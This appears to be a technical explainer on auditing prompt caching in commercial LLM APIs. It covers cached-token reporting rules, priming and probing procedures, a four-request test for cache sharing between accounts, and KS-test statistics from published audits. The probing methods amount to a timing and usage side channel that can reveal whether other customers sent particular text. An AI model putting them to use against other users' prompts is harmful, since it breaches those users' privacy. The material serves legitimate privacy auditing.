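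For years, OpenAI's models produced a cache hit only if a prompt had at least 1,024 tokens and its first 1,024 exactly matched those of an earlier prompt. Beyond that, the hit grew with every 128 additional identical tokens. *Prompt caching* (2026), Microsoft's guide to OpenAI's models on Azure, still gives this rule.

If z is the number of matching tokens, g the reporting step and m the minimum, the count is:

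count = 0, if z < m

count = g × ⌊z/g⌋, if z ≥ m

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Suppose two prompts share 1,500 tokens. With g = 128, they share 11 full steps, so the count is 11 × 128 = 1,408. With g = 16, they share 93 full steps, so the count is 93 × 16 = 1,488. If only 1,000 tokens match and the minimum is 1,024, the count is zero regardless of the step size.

| Matching tokens | Count, g = 1 | Count, g = 16 | Count, g = 128 |
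|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,488 | 1,408 |
| 1,504 | 1,504 | 1,504 | 1,408 |
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 1,536 | 1,536 |

Sun and colleagues show that once a match of z tokens is above the minimum length, it must grow by g − (z mod g) tokens before the cached-token count changes, where g is the block size. A 1,500-token match must grow by 4 tokens if g = 16 and by 36 if g = 128. A 1,000-token match must grow by 24 tokens to reach the 1,024-token minimum, and the count then jumps from 0 to 1,024.

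A client can also use the reported count to infer a range for the match length. With g = 128, a count of 1,408 means that between 1,408 and 1,535 tokens matched. A count of zero is much less precise, since the match could have any length up to 1,023 tokens, even if nothing else prevented a hit.

Microsoft's guide has a sample response with 1,566 input tokens, 1,408 of them cached. If the whole prompt had matched, the formula would give 1,536, so the two prompts probably diverged in the last 158 tokens.

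Even when a prompt is repeated exactly, the cached-token count may not equal the prompt's length, both because of rounding and because the model usually has to process at least the last token again to predict the next one. This would explain why Sun and colleagues got a count of 768 when they repeated a 769-token prompt exactly.

### Current minimums and reporting steps

The table shows the rules the services published as of early December 2026. "Stored end" means the count runs to the end of a stored prefix, without a fixed step.

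| Service | Models | Minimum, in tokens | Reporting step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos from version 5 | 512 | Stored end |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and 5 | 1,024 | Stored end |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | 2,048 | Stored end |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 4,096 | Stored end |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and later | 1,024 | Stored end |
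| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | Varies with request settings | 2,048, with counts rounded down to a multiple of 128 |
| OpenAI | Earlier models | Varies with request settings | Depends on the model, with the same rounding |
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI models from GPT-4o | 1,024 | 128 |
| Google, Gemini API | 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.5 to 3.8 Flash | 4,096 | Not documented |
| Google, Gemini API | 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro | 2,048 | Not documented |
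| AWS, Amazon Bedrock | Claude models | 512 to 4,096 | Stored end |
| AWS, Amazon Bedrock | GPT models | 1,024 | Not documented |
| AWS, Amazon Bedrock | Nova models | 1K | Not documented |
| DeepSeek | Current models | None stated | Stored end |
| Groq | Three gpt-oss models | 128 to 1,024, depending on the model | Not documented |

The minimum length can rise or fall from one model version to the next. For Anthropic's Opus models, it was 1,024 tokens with Opus 4 and 4.1, rose to 4,096 with 4.5 and 4.6, and then fell to 2,048, 1,024 and finally 512 with Opus 5. A test with 3,000 shared tokens could detect cache hits on Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8 but would show only misses on Opus 4.6.

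The minimum can also differ between platforms. For Opus 4.7 it is 2,048 tokens on Anthropic's API and 4,096 on Bedrock, so a 3,000-token prefix could hit on Anthropic's API but never on Bedrock.

Services sometimes change the minimum for an existing model. Lumer and colleagues recorded 4,096 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro in January 2026, and Google now lists 2,048. The documentation may also be out of date. A customer complained on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Implicit Context Caching does not work with Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, that caching had stopped for requests of at least 2,048 tokens. A reply gave the minimum as 4,096 and announced a correction to the documentation. The customer answered that the limit had been 2,048 at launch. An experimenter who sees only zero cached-token counts should therefore try a much longer prompt before drawing conclusions about the cache.

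Amazon's Nova models also limit the cache to 20,000 tokens. If two prompts share 30,000 tokens, the last 10,000 or so should add nothing to the cached-token count or to the time saved.

#### Guessing an undocumented step from examples

Sample responses in the documentation give some hints about steps that services do not publish. In Groq's sample, 4,608 of 4,641 prompt tokens were cached. If the whole prompt matched, the step must be larger than 32, since a step of 32 would have given 4,640. Steps of 64, 128, 256 and 512 all fit. Smaller steps would also fit if only part of the prompt matched.

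The 98 cached tokens in xAI's example fit neither a 1,024-token minimum nor a 128-token step. But the example may be invented, and step sizes differed between routes in the measurements on Grok models described below.

A client with several real counts can find an upper limit on a fixed step by taking the greatest common divisor of the differences between the counts. Counts of 1,408, 1,536 and 1,792 differ by 128 and 256, so the step can't be larger than 128. It could be smaller if the client happened to see only multiples of 128.

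#### Blocks in open-source engines

The operator of a self-hosted server can look up the block size. Addagada notes that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer accepts one-token blocks, which earlier versions allowed.

SGLang calls its blocks pages, and the default page size has long been one token. With that default, its tree can match a 1,500-token prefix exactly. Operators can choose larger pages, so knowing which engine a server runs isn't enough to determine its block size.

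In 2024, DeepSeek stored prefixes in fixed units of 64 tokens and cached nothing shorter. It has since switched to matching complete stored prefixes, because its newer models use sliding-window attention. It also stores prefixes of long texts at fixed intervals, but does not publish the interval length.

### What remains of OpenAI's 128-token steps

For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI has kept the 1,024-token minimum but no longer rounds the cached-token count to multiples of 128. It still rounds the count for earlier models, but 128 is now a misleading guide to how finely the count can change.

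On GPT-5.5, OpenAI places breakpoints every 2,048 tokens, counted from the start of its hidden system message. The service finds the last breakpoint within the match, subtracts the hidden tokens and rounds down to a multiple of 128. If the hidden message has h tokens, breakpoints fall after 2,048 − h visible tokens, 4,096 − h, and so on. The next table assumes h = 300 and a minimum of 1,024 tokens.

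| Matching visible tokens | Visible tokens up to the last breakpoint | Cached-token count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | No breakpoint reached | 0 |
| 1,748 | 1,748 | 1,664 |
| 3,000 | 1,748 | 1,664 |
| 3,795 | 1,748 | 1,664 |
| 3,796 | 3,796 | 3,712 |

Every count in the table is a multiple of 128, but the count rises by 2,048 at a time. The 1,500 shared tokens in the earlier example exceed the minimum but produce no hit. If the minimum is 1,024, a match must be at least 3,071 tokens long to guarantee that it includes an eligible breakpoint, whatever the length of the hidden message.

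A client can use the first positive count to predict the others. Here the first is 1,664, or 384 less than 2,048. If the hidden message is shorter than 2,048 tokens, it must have between 257 and 384 tokens, because rounding can remove up to 127. The next count should be 1,664 + 2,048 = 3,712. The prediction holds only while the request settings stay the same, since some of them change the hidden message.

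Sun and colleagues report one pair of counts that would fit this pattern. When they compared short and long prompts, the hits had 1,792 and 3,840 cached tokens, a difference of exactly 2,048. But ordinary rounding to multiples of 128 could produce the same counts if the prompts had suitable lengths.

Steps this large can break a detection rule that worked on an older model. Fahey's rule for GPT-4o mini required a count above 90% of the 3,891 shared tokens. With a simple step of 128, a full match would give 3,840 and pass. On GPT-5.5, a full match would pass only if the hidden message had between 205 and 512 tokens, and outside that range the rule would reject real hits. If the message were shorter, the match would end just before the second breakpoint, and the count would be less than 2,048. If it were longer, the second breakpoint would fall too early in the visible text for the count to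 exceed 90%.

The minimum has become less certain for models before GPT-5.6. OpenAI states that the minimum varies with a request's tools, images, output format, reasoning effort and verbosity. In January 2026, Lumer and colleagues found a fixed minimum of 1,024 tokens in the documentation for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and AWS still gives that number for GPT-5.5 and earlier models on Bedrock. An experimenter who adds a tool between two tests may therefore change the minimum as well as the prompt.

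### When the count runs to a stored end

Where there is no fixed step, the formula needs a small change. Let B be the set of positions at which an earlier request stored a prefix and at which the service looks for one. Then:

count = the largest b in B with b ≤ z, or 0 if there is none

The formula with a fixed step is the special case in which B contains every multiple of g from the minimum upwards.

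Suppose two prompts on GPT-5.6 share 1,500 tokens, and each has a single explicit breakpoint after token 1,200. The cached-token count is 1,200, and it would be the same if the prompts shared 5,000 tokens. Moving both breakpoints to token 1,500 would raise the count to exactly 1,500, which is not a multiple of 128. The count therefore depends on where the client put the breakpoint, and it gives only a lower bound on the length of the match.

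Sun and colleagues collected token counts for cache hits through five relay programs. Hits at OpenAI always covered 1,408 tokens (11 × 128), while hits at Anthropic covered between 1,066 and 1,074. Neither 1,066 nor 1,074 is a multiple of 8, 16 or 128, so Anthropic does not seem to round its counts to blocks of any usual size.

Breakpoints also let a client choose how precisely to locate the end of a match. AWS requires the whole prefix before a breakpoint to reach the minimum length, but it sets no minimum distance between breakpoints. On a Claude model with a minimum of 1,024 tokens, a client could place breakpoints after 1,100, 1,110, 1,120 and 1,130 tokens. If a second prompt with the same breakpoints differs from token 1,126 onwards, the cached token count should be 1,120, which tells the client where the match ended to within ten tokens. A request can store only four prefixes, so this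 works only when the client already knows roughly where the match ends.

A breakpoint can also come too early. If the only breakpoint in a 10,000-token prompt comes after 400 tokens, Anthropic caches nothing, because the minimum applies to the text before the breakpoint. Tool definitions and system instructions before the breakpoint count towards this minimum, whereas OpenAI's hidden message does not count towards OpenAI's minimum.

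### Measured steps on different routes

Sun and colleagues tested the reporting step directly by sending six requests to each of 11 Grok models on one relay. They sent a long prompt, an exact repeat, three copies with one word changed (word 128, 129 or 130), and then an unrelated prompt. Moving the changed word one place later lengthens the matching part by one word, which is one token if the text is chosen suitably. In their first calibration, the counts for the three altered copies rose one token at a time, from 482 to 483 to 484.

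The table shows the results for five of the 11 models.

| Model | Exact repeat | Word 128 changed | Word 129 changed | Word 130 changed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning | 650 | 484 | 485 | 486 | One token |
| grok-4 | 1,161 | 679 | 997 | 998 | One token in part |
| grok-3-mini | 493 | 2 | 329 | 331 | Two tokens |
| grok-4-20-non-reasoning | 640 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128-token block |
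| grok-4.3 | 640 | 128 | 128 | 448 | 128-token block |

Only one model showed single-token steps across all three changes. Four others, including grok-4, did so for two of the three requests. The remaining request had a much lower count, and may have reached a machine without the stored prefix. Sun and colleagues classified two models as reporting in blocks of 128 tokens. The last four gave two-token steps, gaps, unstable counts or incomplete data.

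The evidence for 128-token blocks is weaker than the classification suggests. The 448 tokens for grok-4.3 are a multiple of 64 but not of 128. On the model in the first row, the changed prompts matched for about 485 tokens. If the match was about as long on grok-4.3, a step of 128 would have given 384, and a step of 64 would have given 448. The counts of 128 might then come from text that the service puts before every prompt, rather than from hits on the test prompt. Deciding between 64 and 128 would require changing the prompt at more positions, spread over several hundred tokens.

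The models differed, so a step measured on one may not hold for another from the same family. Sun and colleagues conclude that the step is specific to the route. The relay may send different models to different servers, and its routing can change. A later attempt to repeat the first calibration failed because the control request had too few cached tokens.

#### How often one more token becomes visible

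When the cached-token count rises in steps of g tokens, one more matching token changes the count only if the match was one token short of a boundary. If match lengths are spread evenly, this happens in 1/g of cases. Sun and colleagues checked this prediction offline at 192 positions in test texts, using three tokenizers.

| Reporting step | Positions where one more token changed the count | Share | Predicted share |
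|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 96 to 97 | 50% to 51% | 50% |
| 4 | 48 to 49 | 25% to 26% | 25% |
| 8 | 16 to 17 | 8% to 9% | 12.5% |

The result for a step of 8 is below the prediction because the test lengths were not spread evenly, and fewer fell just before a boundary. The same rule gives about 6% for a step of 16 tokens, 0.8% for 128, and 0.05% for GPT-5.5, with breakpoints 2,048 tokens apart.

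To be sure of seeing a difference, an experimenter has to lengthen the match by at least one full step. If the count rises in steps of g = 128 tokens and the match is already above the minimum, adding 128 matching tokens always raises the count.

### The effect on timing

Minimum lengths also limit the timing signal, because a service saves no time on a prefix it does not store. A hit on a prefix just above the minimum often saves too little time to detect. At the rate Sun and Xiao measured for Claude Haiku 5.5, a hit on 512 tokens would save about 11 ms, far less than the usual variation between short requests to Anthropic.

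The time saved depends on how many tokens the server reuses, which may be more than it reports. Suppose a server with 16-token blocks reuses 1,488 tokens but rounds the reported count down to 1,408. In principle, a client could detect the extra 80 tokens because the first output token would arrive slightly earlier. At 0.055 ms per token, the average saving in Addagada's longer test, the difference would be about 4 ms, which a client on the public internet could hardly notice.

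If the service can resume only at a stored end, the time saved increases in the same steps as the cached-token count. In the GPT-5.5 example, extending a match from 1,748 to 3,795 tokens should save no more time. One more matching token then lets the service reuse another 2,048. Large steps hide small differences between prompts but make each change easier to detect. At Addagada's rate, a step of 16 tokens saves less than 1 ms, and a step of 2,048 saves more than 100 ms.

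Smaller blocks may not give a client a finer timing signal. On the GPUs that Sun and Xiao tested, with vLLM's 16-token blocks, only about one additional matching token in 128 saved noticeable time. The share would be the same with single-token pages, because every matching token would count but computing time would still jump only once every 128 tokens.

A shared prefix of about 5,000 tokens exceeds every minimum in the table and, at most of these services, leaves a wide margin for differences in how they count tokens. On models that rely on breakpoints, the client still has to place a breakpoint after the shared prefix.

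## How does an experimenter make sure of a hit and of a miss?

An experimenter can be almost certain of a miss by sending a long random text that nobody has sent before. A hit is harder to arrange because, although priming requests can store a prefix, the service decides which machine handles the probe. Even on their own two-machine cluster, Sun and Xiao saw cached tokens in only 2,758 of 3,161 probes that should have hit (87%).

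Failed hits narrow the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative curves, and so do supposed misses that come from the cache. If a fraction s of the intended hits and a fraction c of the supposed misses really hit, then:

measured gap = (s − c) × true gap

If c is as large as s, the gap disappears even though the cache works.

### Random letters for misses, priming for hits

Gu and colleagues collected their timings as follows:

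1. For a miss, the client generates 5,000 random letters in upper or lower case, separated by spaces. It sends them once and times the response.
2. For a hit, it generates another prompt of this kind and sends it 1, 5 or 25 times in a row to prime the cache.
3. It then sends a probe with the same first 4,750 letters (95%) and a new random ending. It times only this response.
4. It repeats these steps until it has 250 timings of each kind, taking hits and misses in random order.

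A statistical test then compares the two sets of timings. In a simpler first round, the probe was an exact copy of the priming prompt.

Single letters keep the prompts equally long, so a difference in length can't be mistaken for a cache hit. Accidental matches are as unlikely as with Fahey's prompts. The probability that two prompts share their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵. A test with 500 different prompts has about 125,000 pairs, and the chance that any pair matches this way is below 10⁻¹⁹. Each miss needs a new prompt because sending a prompt once may cache it.

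A hit on a prompt with a new ending shows that the service reuses prefixes and doesn't only recognise whole prompts. The new ending has to be short, because in tests with 1,000-token prompts, hits became harder to tell from misses as the shared part shrank, until timing could distinguish them no better than chance.

The experimenter keeps each probe with its priming requests, so the cache entry has little time to expire, and randomizes the order of these complete samples. Changes in network delay and server load then affect hits and misses about equally. Fahey achieved much the same by alternating misses and probes.

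In a test with two accounts, the account that sends the probes should also send the requests meant to miss. Otherwise, a difference between the accounts, such as a slower connection, could look like an effect of the cache. The paper's formal description follows this rule, although a later passage assigns the misses to the priming account, probably by mistake.

The groups may still differ in one way. While one account sends 25 priming requests, the other sits idle, and its connection may close, which would delay the probe. The experimenter can remove this difference by also having the priming account send 25 unrelated prompts before each miss, but this nearly doubles the number of tokens.

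### How many priming requests a test needs

One priming request is enough if the probe reaches the machine that stored the prefix. Gu and colleagues tried one request first, then 5, then 25, and stopped as soon as they detected caching. The table shows some of their p-values for a single user, based on times measured by the client.

| API | 1 priming request | 5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶⁸ | not needed | not needed |
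| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | 9.6 × 10⁻³⁷ | not needed | not needed |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 5.0 × 10⁻²² | not needed |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | not needed |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | 0.20 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴² |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 0.03 | 0.10 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² |

An audit with only one priming request would have overlooked caching at the last four.

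A simple model explains why more priming helps. If a service spreads requests at random over N machines with separate caches, a probe sent after V priming requests hits with this probability:

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^V

| Machines | V = 1 | V = 5 | V = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 41% | 93% |
| 35 | 3% | 13% | 52% |

The last row roughly fits OpenAI's embedding model. With 35 machines, the formula predicts about seven hits among 25 identical requests, close to the six and seven fast responses that Gu and colleagues got for two of their prompts. If the formula is right, about half the probes in that test missed the cache, even after 25 priming requests.

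Many services do not route requests at random. OpenAI now chooses a machine partly from a hash of the first tokens, so a probe that starts with the same tokens as the priming prompt tends to reach the same machine. But if the client sends 25 priming requests within a minute, some can overflow to other machines. This may help, since it leaves copies of the prefix on several machines.

Customers have seen similar delays before the first hit. In *How is prompt_cache_key actually used in API calls?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user described sending the same 1,239-token prompt five times. The first four responses showed no cached tokens, and the fifth, about two minutes after the first, showed 1,024. Someone who stopped after four requests could have concluded that caching was off. Another user sent batches of 50 requests, with one request every two seconds, and started getting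 frequent hits only about halfway through, at a rate of about 80%. These are anecdotes about older models, and they don't show whether the number of requests or the waiting time made the difference.

Priming accounts for most of the cost of a timing test. With 25 priming requests, each pair of timings takes 27 requests, so 250 pairs of 5,000-token prompts use about 34 million tokens. At 2024 prices, this cost between $1.69 and $8.44 per test. With one priming request per pair, the same test uses 3.75 million tokens.

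### Why a second probe of the same prefix does not count

Averaging repeated probes reduces timing noise, but the first probe may store the prefix itself, an effect Sun and Xiao call cache pollution. Sending a text 20 times to one machine produces one miss and then 19 hits if nobody has sent it before, and 20 hits if somebody has. Only the first probe differs, so averaging nearly hides the difference.

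Waiting for the entry to expire doesn't solve the problem, because the entry the experimenter was looking for may expire too. OpenAI also doesn't let clients clear the cache manually.

#### Sending the probes almost at once

Another idea is to send several probes so close together that none has time to store the prefix for the others. Sun and Xiao tried this on their own cluster with bursts of eight probes, which typically reached the gateway within 5 to 14 ms. In at least 99.6% of trials, only one probe per machine computed the prefix.

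The paper gives two reasons why few probes in a burst are useful. The serving engine adds a prompt's blocks to the cache when it schedules the prompt, before it has finished computing them, so the next probe on that machine finds a match. The router also records the prefix as soon as it sends out the first probe, and then tends to send the others to the same machine. On average, the eight probes reached between 1.57 and 1.94 machines in a cluster of two, and between 2.11 and 3.11 in a cluster of four, so a burst of eight yielded at most about three useful probes on average.

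The other probes still carried some information. For hits on 7,168 tokens in the cluster of two, the first probe had a single-probe advantage of 0.658, and the remaining seven had between 0.477 and 0.654. Perhaps whenever the first probe missed, the others had to wait while it computed the prefix. In that case they largely repeated the first probe's measurement, and treating all eight as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

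Anthropic makes a cache entry available only after the first response begins, so a burst of requests might produce more separate misses there. Sun and Xiao did not try this on a commercial service.

#### Independent probes and misses without a trace

The reliable remedy is to give each probe a fresh prefix and its own priming requests, as both teams did. This works for an auditor who controls both accounts, but someone testing whether a stranger has sent a particular text gets only one clean probe per machine until the cache entry expires.

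Misses are easier to repeat. On GPT-5.6 and later models, a request in explicit mode without any breakpoints neither reads the cache nor writes to it, so a client can time the same text as a miss many times and send a normal probe only at the end. Leaving out `cache_control` should have the same effect in Anthropic's API. The timings are comparable only if the requests are otherwise identical.

### Four requests between two accounts

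If a service reports cached tokens, a much shorter test can show whether two accounts share a cache. Sun and colleagues used four requests from two accounts they controlled, A and B. P is a fresh random prompt above the minimum cacheable length, and P′ is an unrelated prompt built the same way.

1. A sends P. The count should be zero because nobody has sent P before.
2. B sends P. This is the actual test.
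3. A repeats P. A positive count shows that an entry exists and that A can read it.
4. B sends P′. A count of zero shows that B does not get cached tokens for just any text.

The four cached-token counts, written in order, form a pattern. In the table, h is any number above zero.

| Pattern | What it permits one to conclude |
|---|---|
| [0, h, h, 0] | B read an entry that A had created, so B can reach A's entries on this route at this time. |
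| [0, 0, h, 0] | A could read an entry for P, but B did not. This fits separate caches without proving them. |
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | Nothing. The service may never have stored P, or A's repeat may have gone to another machine. |
| [0, h, 0, 0] | Inconclusive under the team's rules, although B's count is hard to explain without sharing. |
| Above 0 in the first or last place | P was not fresh, or the count includes text that all prompts share. |

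With a shared OpenAI credential, all five relay programs in the study produced [0, 1408, 1408, 0]. Only A had sent P before B's request, so B's 1,408 cached tokens must have come from A's entry. The final zero shows that they didn't come from a fixed text in front of every prompt. When the team gave each customer a separate credential in two of the programs, the pattern changed to [0, 0, 1408, 0]. Caching still worked for A and only B lost access, so the change is better evidence than either pattern alone.

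A positive result shows only that B can read A's entries. Caches can differ for reading and writing, so the experimenter needs a second test with the roles reversed to show that A can read B's. Two commercial relays gave [0, 1024, 1024, 0] in both directions.

#### Why the pattern [0, 0, h, 0] is weaker than it looks

B's request can also store P. If the accounts share a cache, A's repeat request may then hit the entry B just created, even though B missed A's entry.

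Suppose a service has two machines with separate stores and picks one at random for each request. If the accounts share entries, B goes to the machine without P in half of all trials, misses, and stores P there. Both machines now hold the prefix, so A's repeat always hits, and the result is [0, 0, h, 0]. If the accounts do not share entries, B always misses, and A's repeat hits A's own entry half the time. The same pattern therefore appears in half of all trials either way, so in this example it can't be used to tell whether the accounts share entries.

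Real services try to send the same prefix to the same machine, which makes the pattern more informative, but a single trial is still weak evidence. Repeating the trial with fresh prompts helps. In the two-machine example with sharing, the chance that B misses in all five trials is 1 in 32. An extra repeat by A before B's turn would also show that the entry existed before B could have created one.

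After a cached request, the relay OpenRouter sends a customer's later requests to the same provider endpoint to increase the chance of a hit. This makes A's repeat more likely to hit, while B's first request may go to a different endpoint and miss. Sun and colleagues therefore fixed the order of providers in their OpenRouter comparison. They treated a trial as inconclusive if the requests reached different models, took routes that were not comparable, or involved a retry.

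They also fixed in advance the accounts, the schedule and the rules for excluding trials, and they kept the first valid run whatever its result. Otherwise, an experimenter who disliked a result could repeat the experiment until it gave a different one.

### Common errors and their symptoms

| Error | Typical symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The supposed misses come from the cache | Both groups are equally fast | Check the cached-token count of every miss |
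| Hits and misses come from different times of day | A gap appears although all counts are zero | Mix the two groups |
| Entries expire before the probe | Intended hits are slow and have a count of zero | Probe soon after priming |
| The client or a relay retries silently | A "miss" has cached tokens, or a few times are very long | Switch off retries and log every attempt |
| A relay returns a stored answer | The whole response is fast and repeats an earlier one word for word | Change the end of the prompt |
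| A setting changes between priming and probe | The count is zero although the text is identical | Record the settings that the response reports |

Addagada warns that when supposed misses are served from the cache, the result looks negative, because the hit time divided by the miss time comes out near 1. He set conditions in advance that a run had to meet. The server's counter had to show a hit rate below 5% among the misses, and it showed 0.7%. The misses also had to take at least as long as the hardware needs to compute the full prompt. For his longer prompt, that is about 103 ms at the A100's peak speed, and the measured average was 149.6 ms. Two separate blocks of measurements also had to agree, and they differed by 1.14%. An API customer cannot read the counter and rarely knows the GPU, so the main check left is the cached-token count.

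Mixing hits and misses keeps changes in load over the day from creating a false timing gap between them, but those changes still add noise. Sun and Xiao subtracted the median time of each load stage before combining their timings. This works only if every stage contains both hits and misses. If all the hits were in one stage and all the misses in another, subtracting the medians would also remove the real difference.

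Cache entries can expire before they are probed if a script primes all the prompts first and sends all the probes afterwards. With 250 prompts, five priming requests each and one request per second, the gap between priming and probing is about 21 minutes for the first prompt and about 4 minutes for the last. If entries last five minutes, nearly all the hits come from the end of the run.

A silent retry can hit the prefix that the first attempt stored, and the experimenter then records a hit as a miss. If the timer covers both attempts, the recorded time is instead far too long. Retries in a relay can also change the cache scope. In NewAPI, one of the programs that Sun and colleagues examined, a retry can move a request to a lower-priority group of credentials, crossing a boundary that the operator meant to keep.

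Some relays have a response cache, which stores complete answers and returns them without contacting the provider. Addagada distinguishes caches that require an identical prompt from semantic caches, which accept a sufficiently similar one. Changing the end of the prompt prevents a match in the first kind, but a semantic cache might still accept a prompt that is 95% the same. One-token answers are too short to show whether the relay is repeating a stored answer, so a few trial requests with longer answers are a useful check.

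**Changed settings.** OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* describes a tool that compares a response with an earlier one and identifies the first difference that prevented reuse. Some differences are outside the client's control, as when a fallback or an A/B test switches the model, or the service tier differs from the one requested. The tool works only within one organisation, so in the four-request test it could explain why a repeat by A failed, but not why B missed in another organisation. The tool also treats a changed `prompt_cache_key` as a special case. After the key changes, the usage fields can report a miss although no physical miss occurred, so the response may be as fast as a hit even though its cached-token count is zero.

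## Which statistical tests show that a service caches prompts?

Timings show that a service caches prompts if responses to intended cache hits arrive sooner than responses to misses by more than chance would explain. Gu and colleagues used a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to detect caching at 8 of 17 providers in 2024. With 250 timings in each group, their strict threshold required a gap of about 27 percentage points between the cumulative distributions of hit and miss times. Other tests need fewer timings under some conditions, and cached-token counts need much simpler statistics.

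### The null hypothesis and the KS test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the experimenter tries to refute. Here, the null hypothesis is that the service does not cache prompts within the cache scope under test. In Gu and colleagues' more exact definition, the API stores nothing about the first user's prompt that changes the TTFT of any later prompt from the second user. If that is true, priming has no effect, so the hit and miss procedures both produce misses and their times follow the same distribution.

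The KS test compares two cumulative curves. Let H(t) be the share of intended hits that have arrived by time t, and M(t) the same share for misses. The one-sided statistic is the largest lead of the hits:

D = the maximum of H(t) − M(t) over all times t

If 60% of the intended hits and 20% of the misses have arrived within 400 ms, and the hits are never ahead by more than this 40-point gap, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.40.

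The p-value is the probability of getting a D at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. For n hits and m misses, it is approximately:

p ≈ exp(−2 × D² × n × m / (n + m))

With 250 timings in each group, this becomes exp(−250 × D²). Setting p to 10⁻⁸ gives D = √(18.4/250) = 0.271. D rises in steps of 1/250, so the smallest value that passes is 0.272, meaning that within some length of time, 68 more intended hits than intended misses had arrived. A p threshold of 0.05 would require a D of only 0.11, but about one in 20 tests of services without caching would falsely detect it.

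Gu and colleagues ran the test with *ks_2samp*, a function in the free Python library SciPy. It calculates exact p-values for samples of fewer than 10,000 and also returns the time at which the gap is largest. Its direction setting is easy to get wrong because "greater" refers to the height of the cumulative curve. To test whether hits are faster, the experimenter must enter the hit times first and choose "greater", even though faster times are smaller numbers.

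### What the 2024 audit found

Gu and colleagues tested each API in up to four rounds, from clients in California. In the first round, one user sent 25 priming requests and then repeated the same prompt exactly. The later rounds used prompts with a shared prefix and different endings, sent by one user, then by two users in the same organisation, and finally by users in different organisations. The researchers moved an API to the next round only if they had detected caching in the previous one. Where a provider had no organisations, the last round used two different users.

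The audit found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. The table gives p-values for client-side times, except for Replicate, which had only server-side times. The gap is the value of D that corresponds to the p-value between customers.

| API | p, exact repeat by one user | p, shared prefix between customers | Gap between customers | Priming requests | Widest sharing found |
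|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 1.00 | 1 | All customers |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 0.77 | 1 | All customers |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.57 | 5 | All customers |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴² | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.43 | 25 | All customers |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.41 | 25 | All customers |
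| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.38 | 1 | All customers |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.30 | 5 | All customers |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1 | Organisation |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.41 | 0.06 | 1 | Organisation |

For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the tests with 5 and 25 priming requests also found no evidence that different customers shared a cache. The tests between users of the same organisation did find evidence of sharing, with p-values of 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ for Claude 3 Haiku and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ for GPT-4o mini. Both results agreed with the providers' documentation at the time.

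Replicate's p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ is the smallest this test can produce with 250 timings in each group, and it means that every intended hit was faster than every miss. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁴⁹ ways to divide 500 timings into two groups of 250, and only one puts the 250 fastest in the hit group. The approximate formula gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ for the same result, so it is unreliable at this extreme, although the conclusion would be the same.

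OpenAI's embedding model produced cache hits on prompts with different endings, so Gu and colleagues concluded that it was decoder-only, which OpenAI had not made public.

The audit detected no caching at the other nine providers, with p-values between 0.17 and 0.96. One of them, DeepSeek, did cache prompts, as its cached-token counts proved.

#### Correcting for several tests

Running several tests and accepting any positive result raises the risk of a false alarm. The total risk can be as high as the number of tests times the risk of each, as Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) explain in *SILENT*, a paper on testing software for timing leaks. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests.

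Gu and colleagues divided their significance threshold by three when they tried up to three different numbers of priming requests, and by two when they had both client and server times. With both corrections, the threshold was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, which requires a gap of at least 0.284. Lepton's server-side result between customers had exactly that gap (p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹). The result would have missed the threshold if the hits' largest lead had been 70 timings instead of 71.

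The table contains one exception to the paper's claim that all available timing methods were significant for the APIs where it detected caching. For exact repeats on OpenAI's embedding model, the client-side p-value was 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, above the audit's corrected threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁹. The server-side value of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ passed, and later rounds gave much clearer results, so the conclusion that this API caches prompts still holds.

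The audit did not correct for the number of APIs and rounds, but this makes little difference at such a strict threshold. The four rounds covered 44 combinations of API and cache scope, so the risk of even one false alarm was below one in two million.

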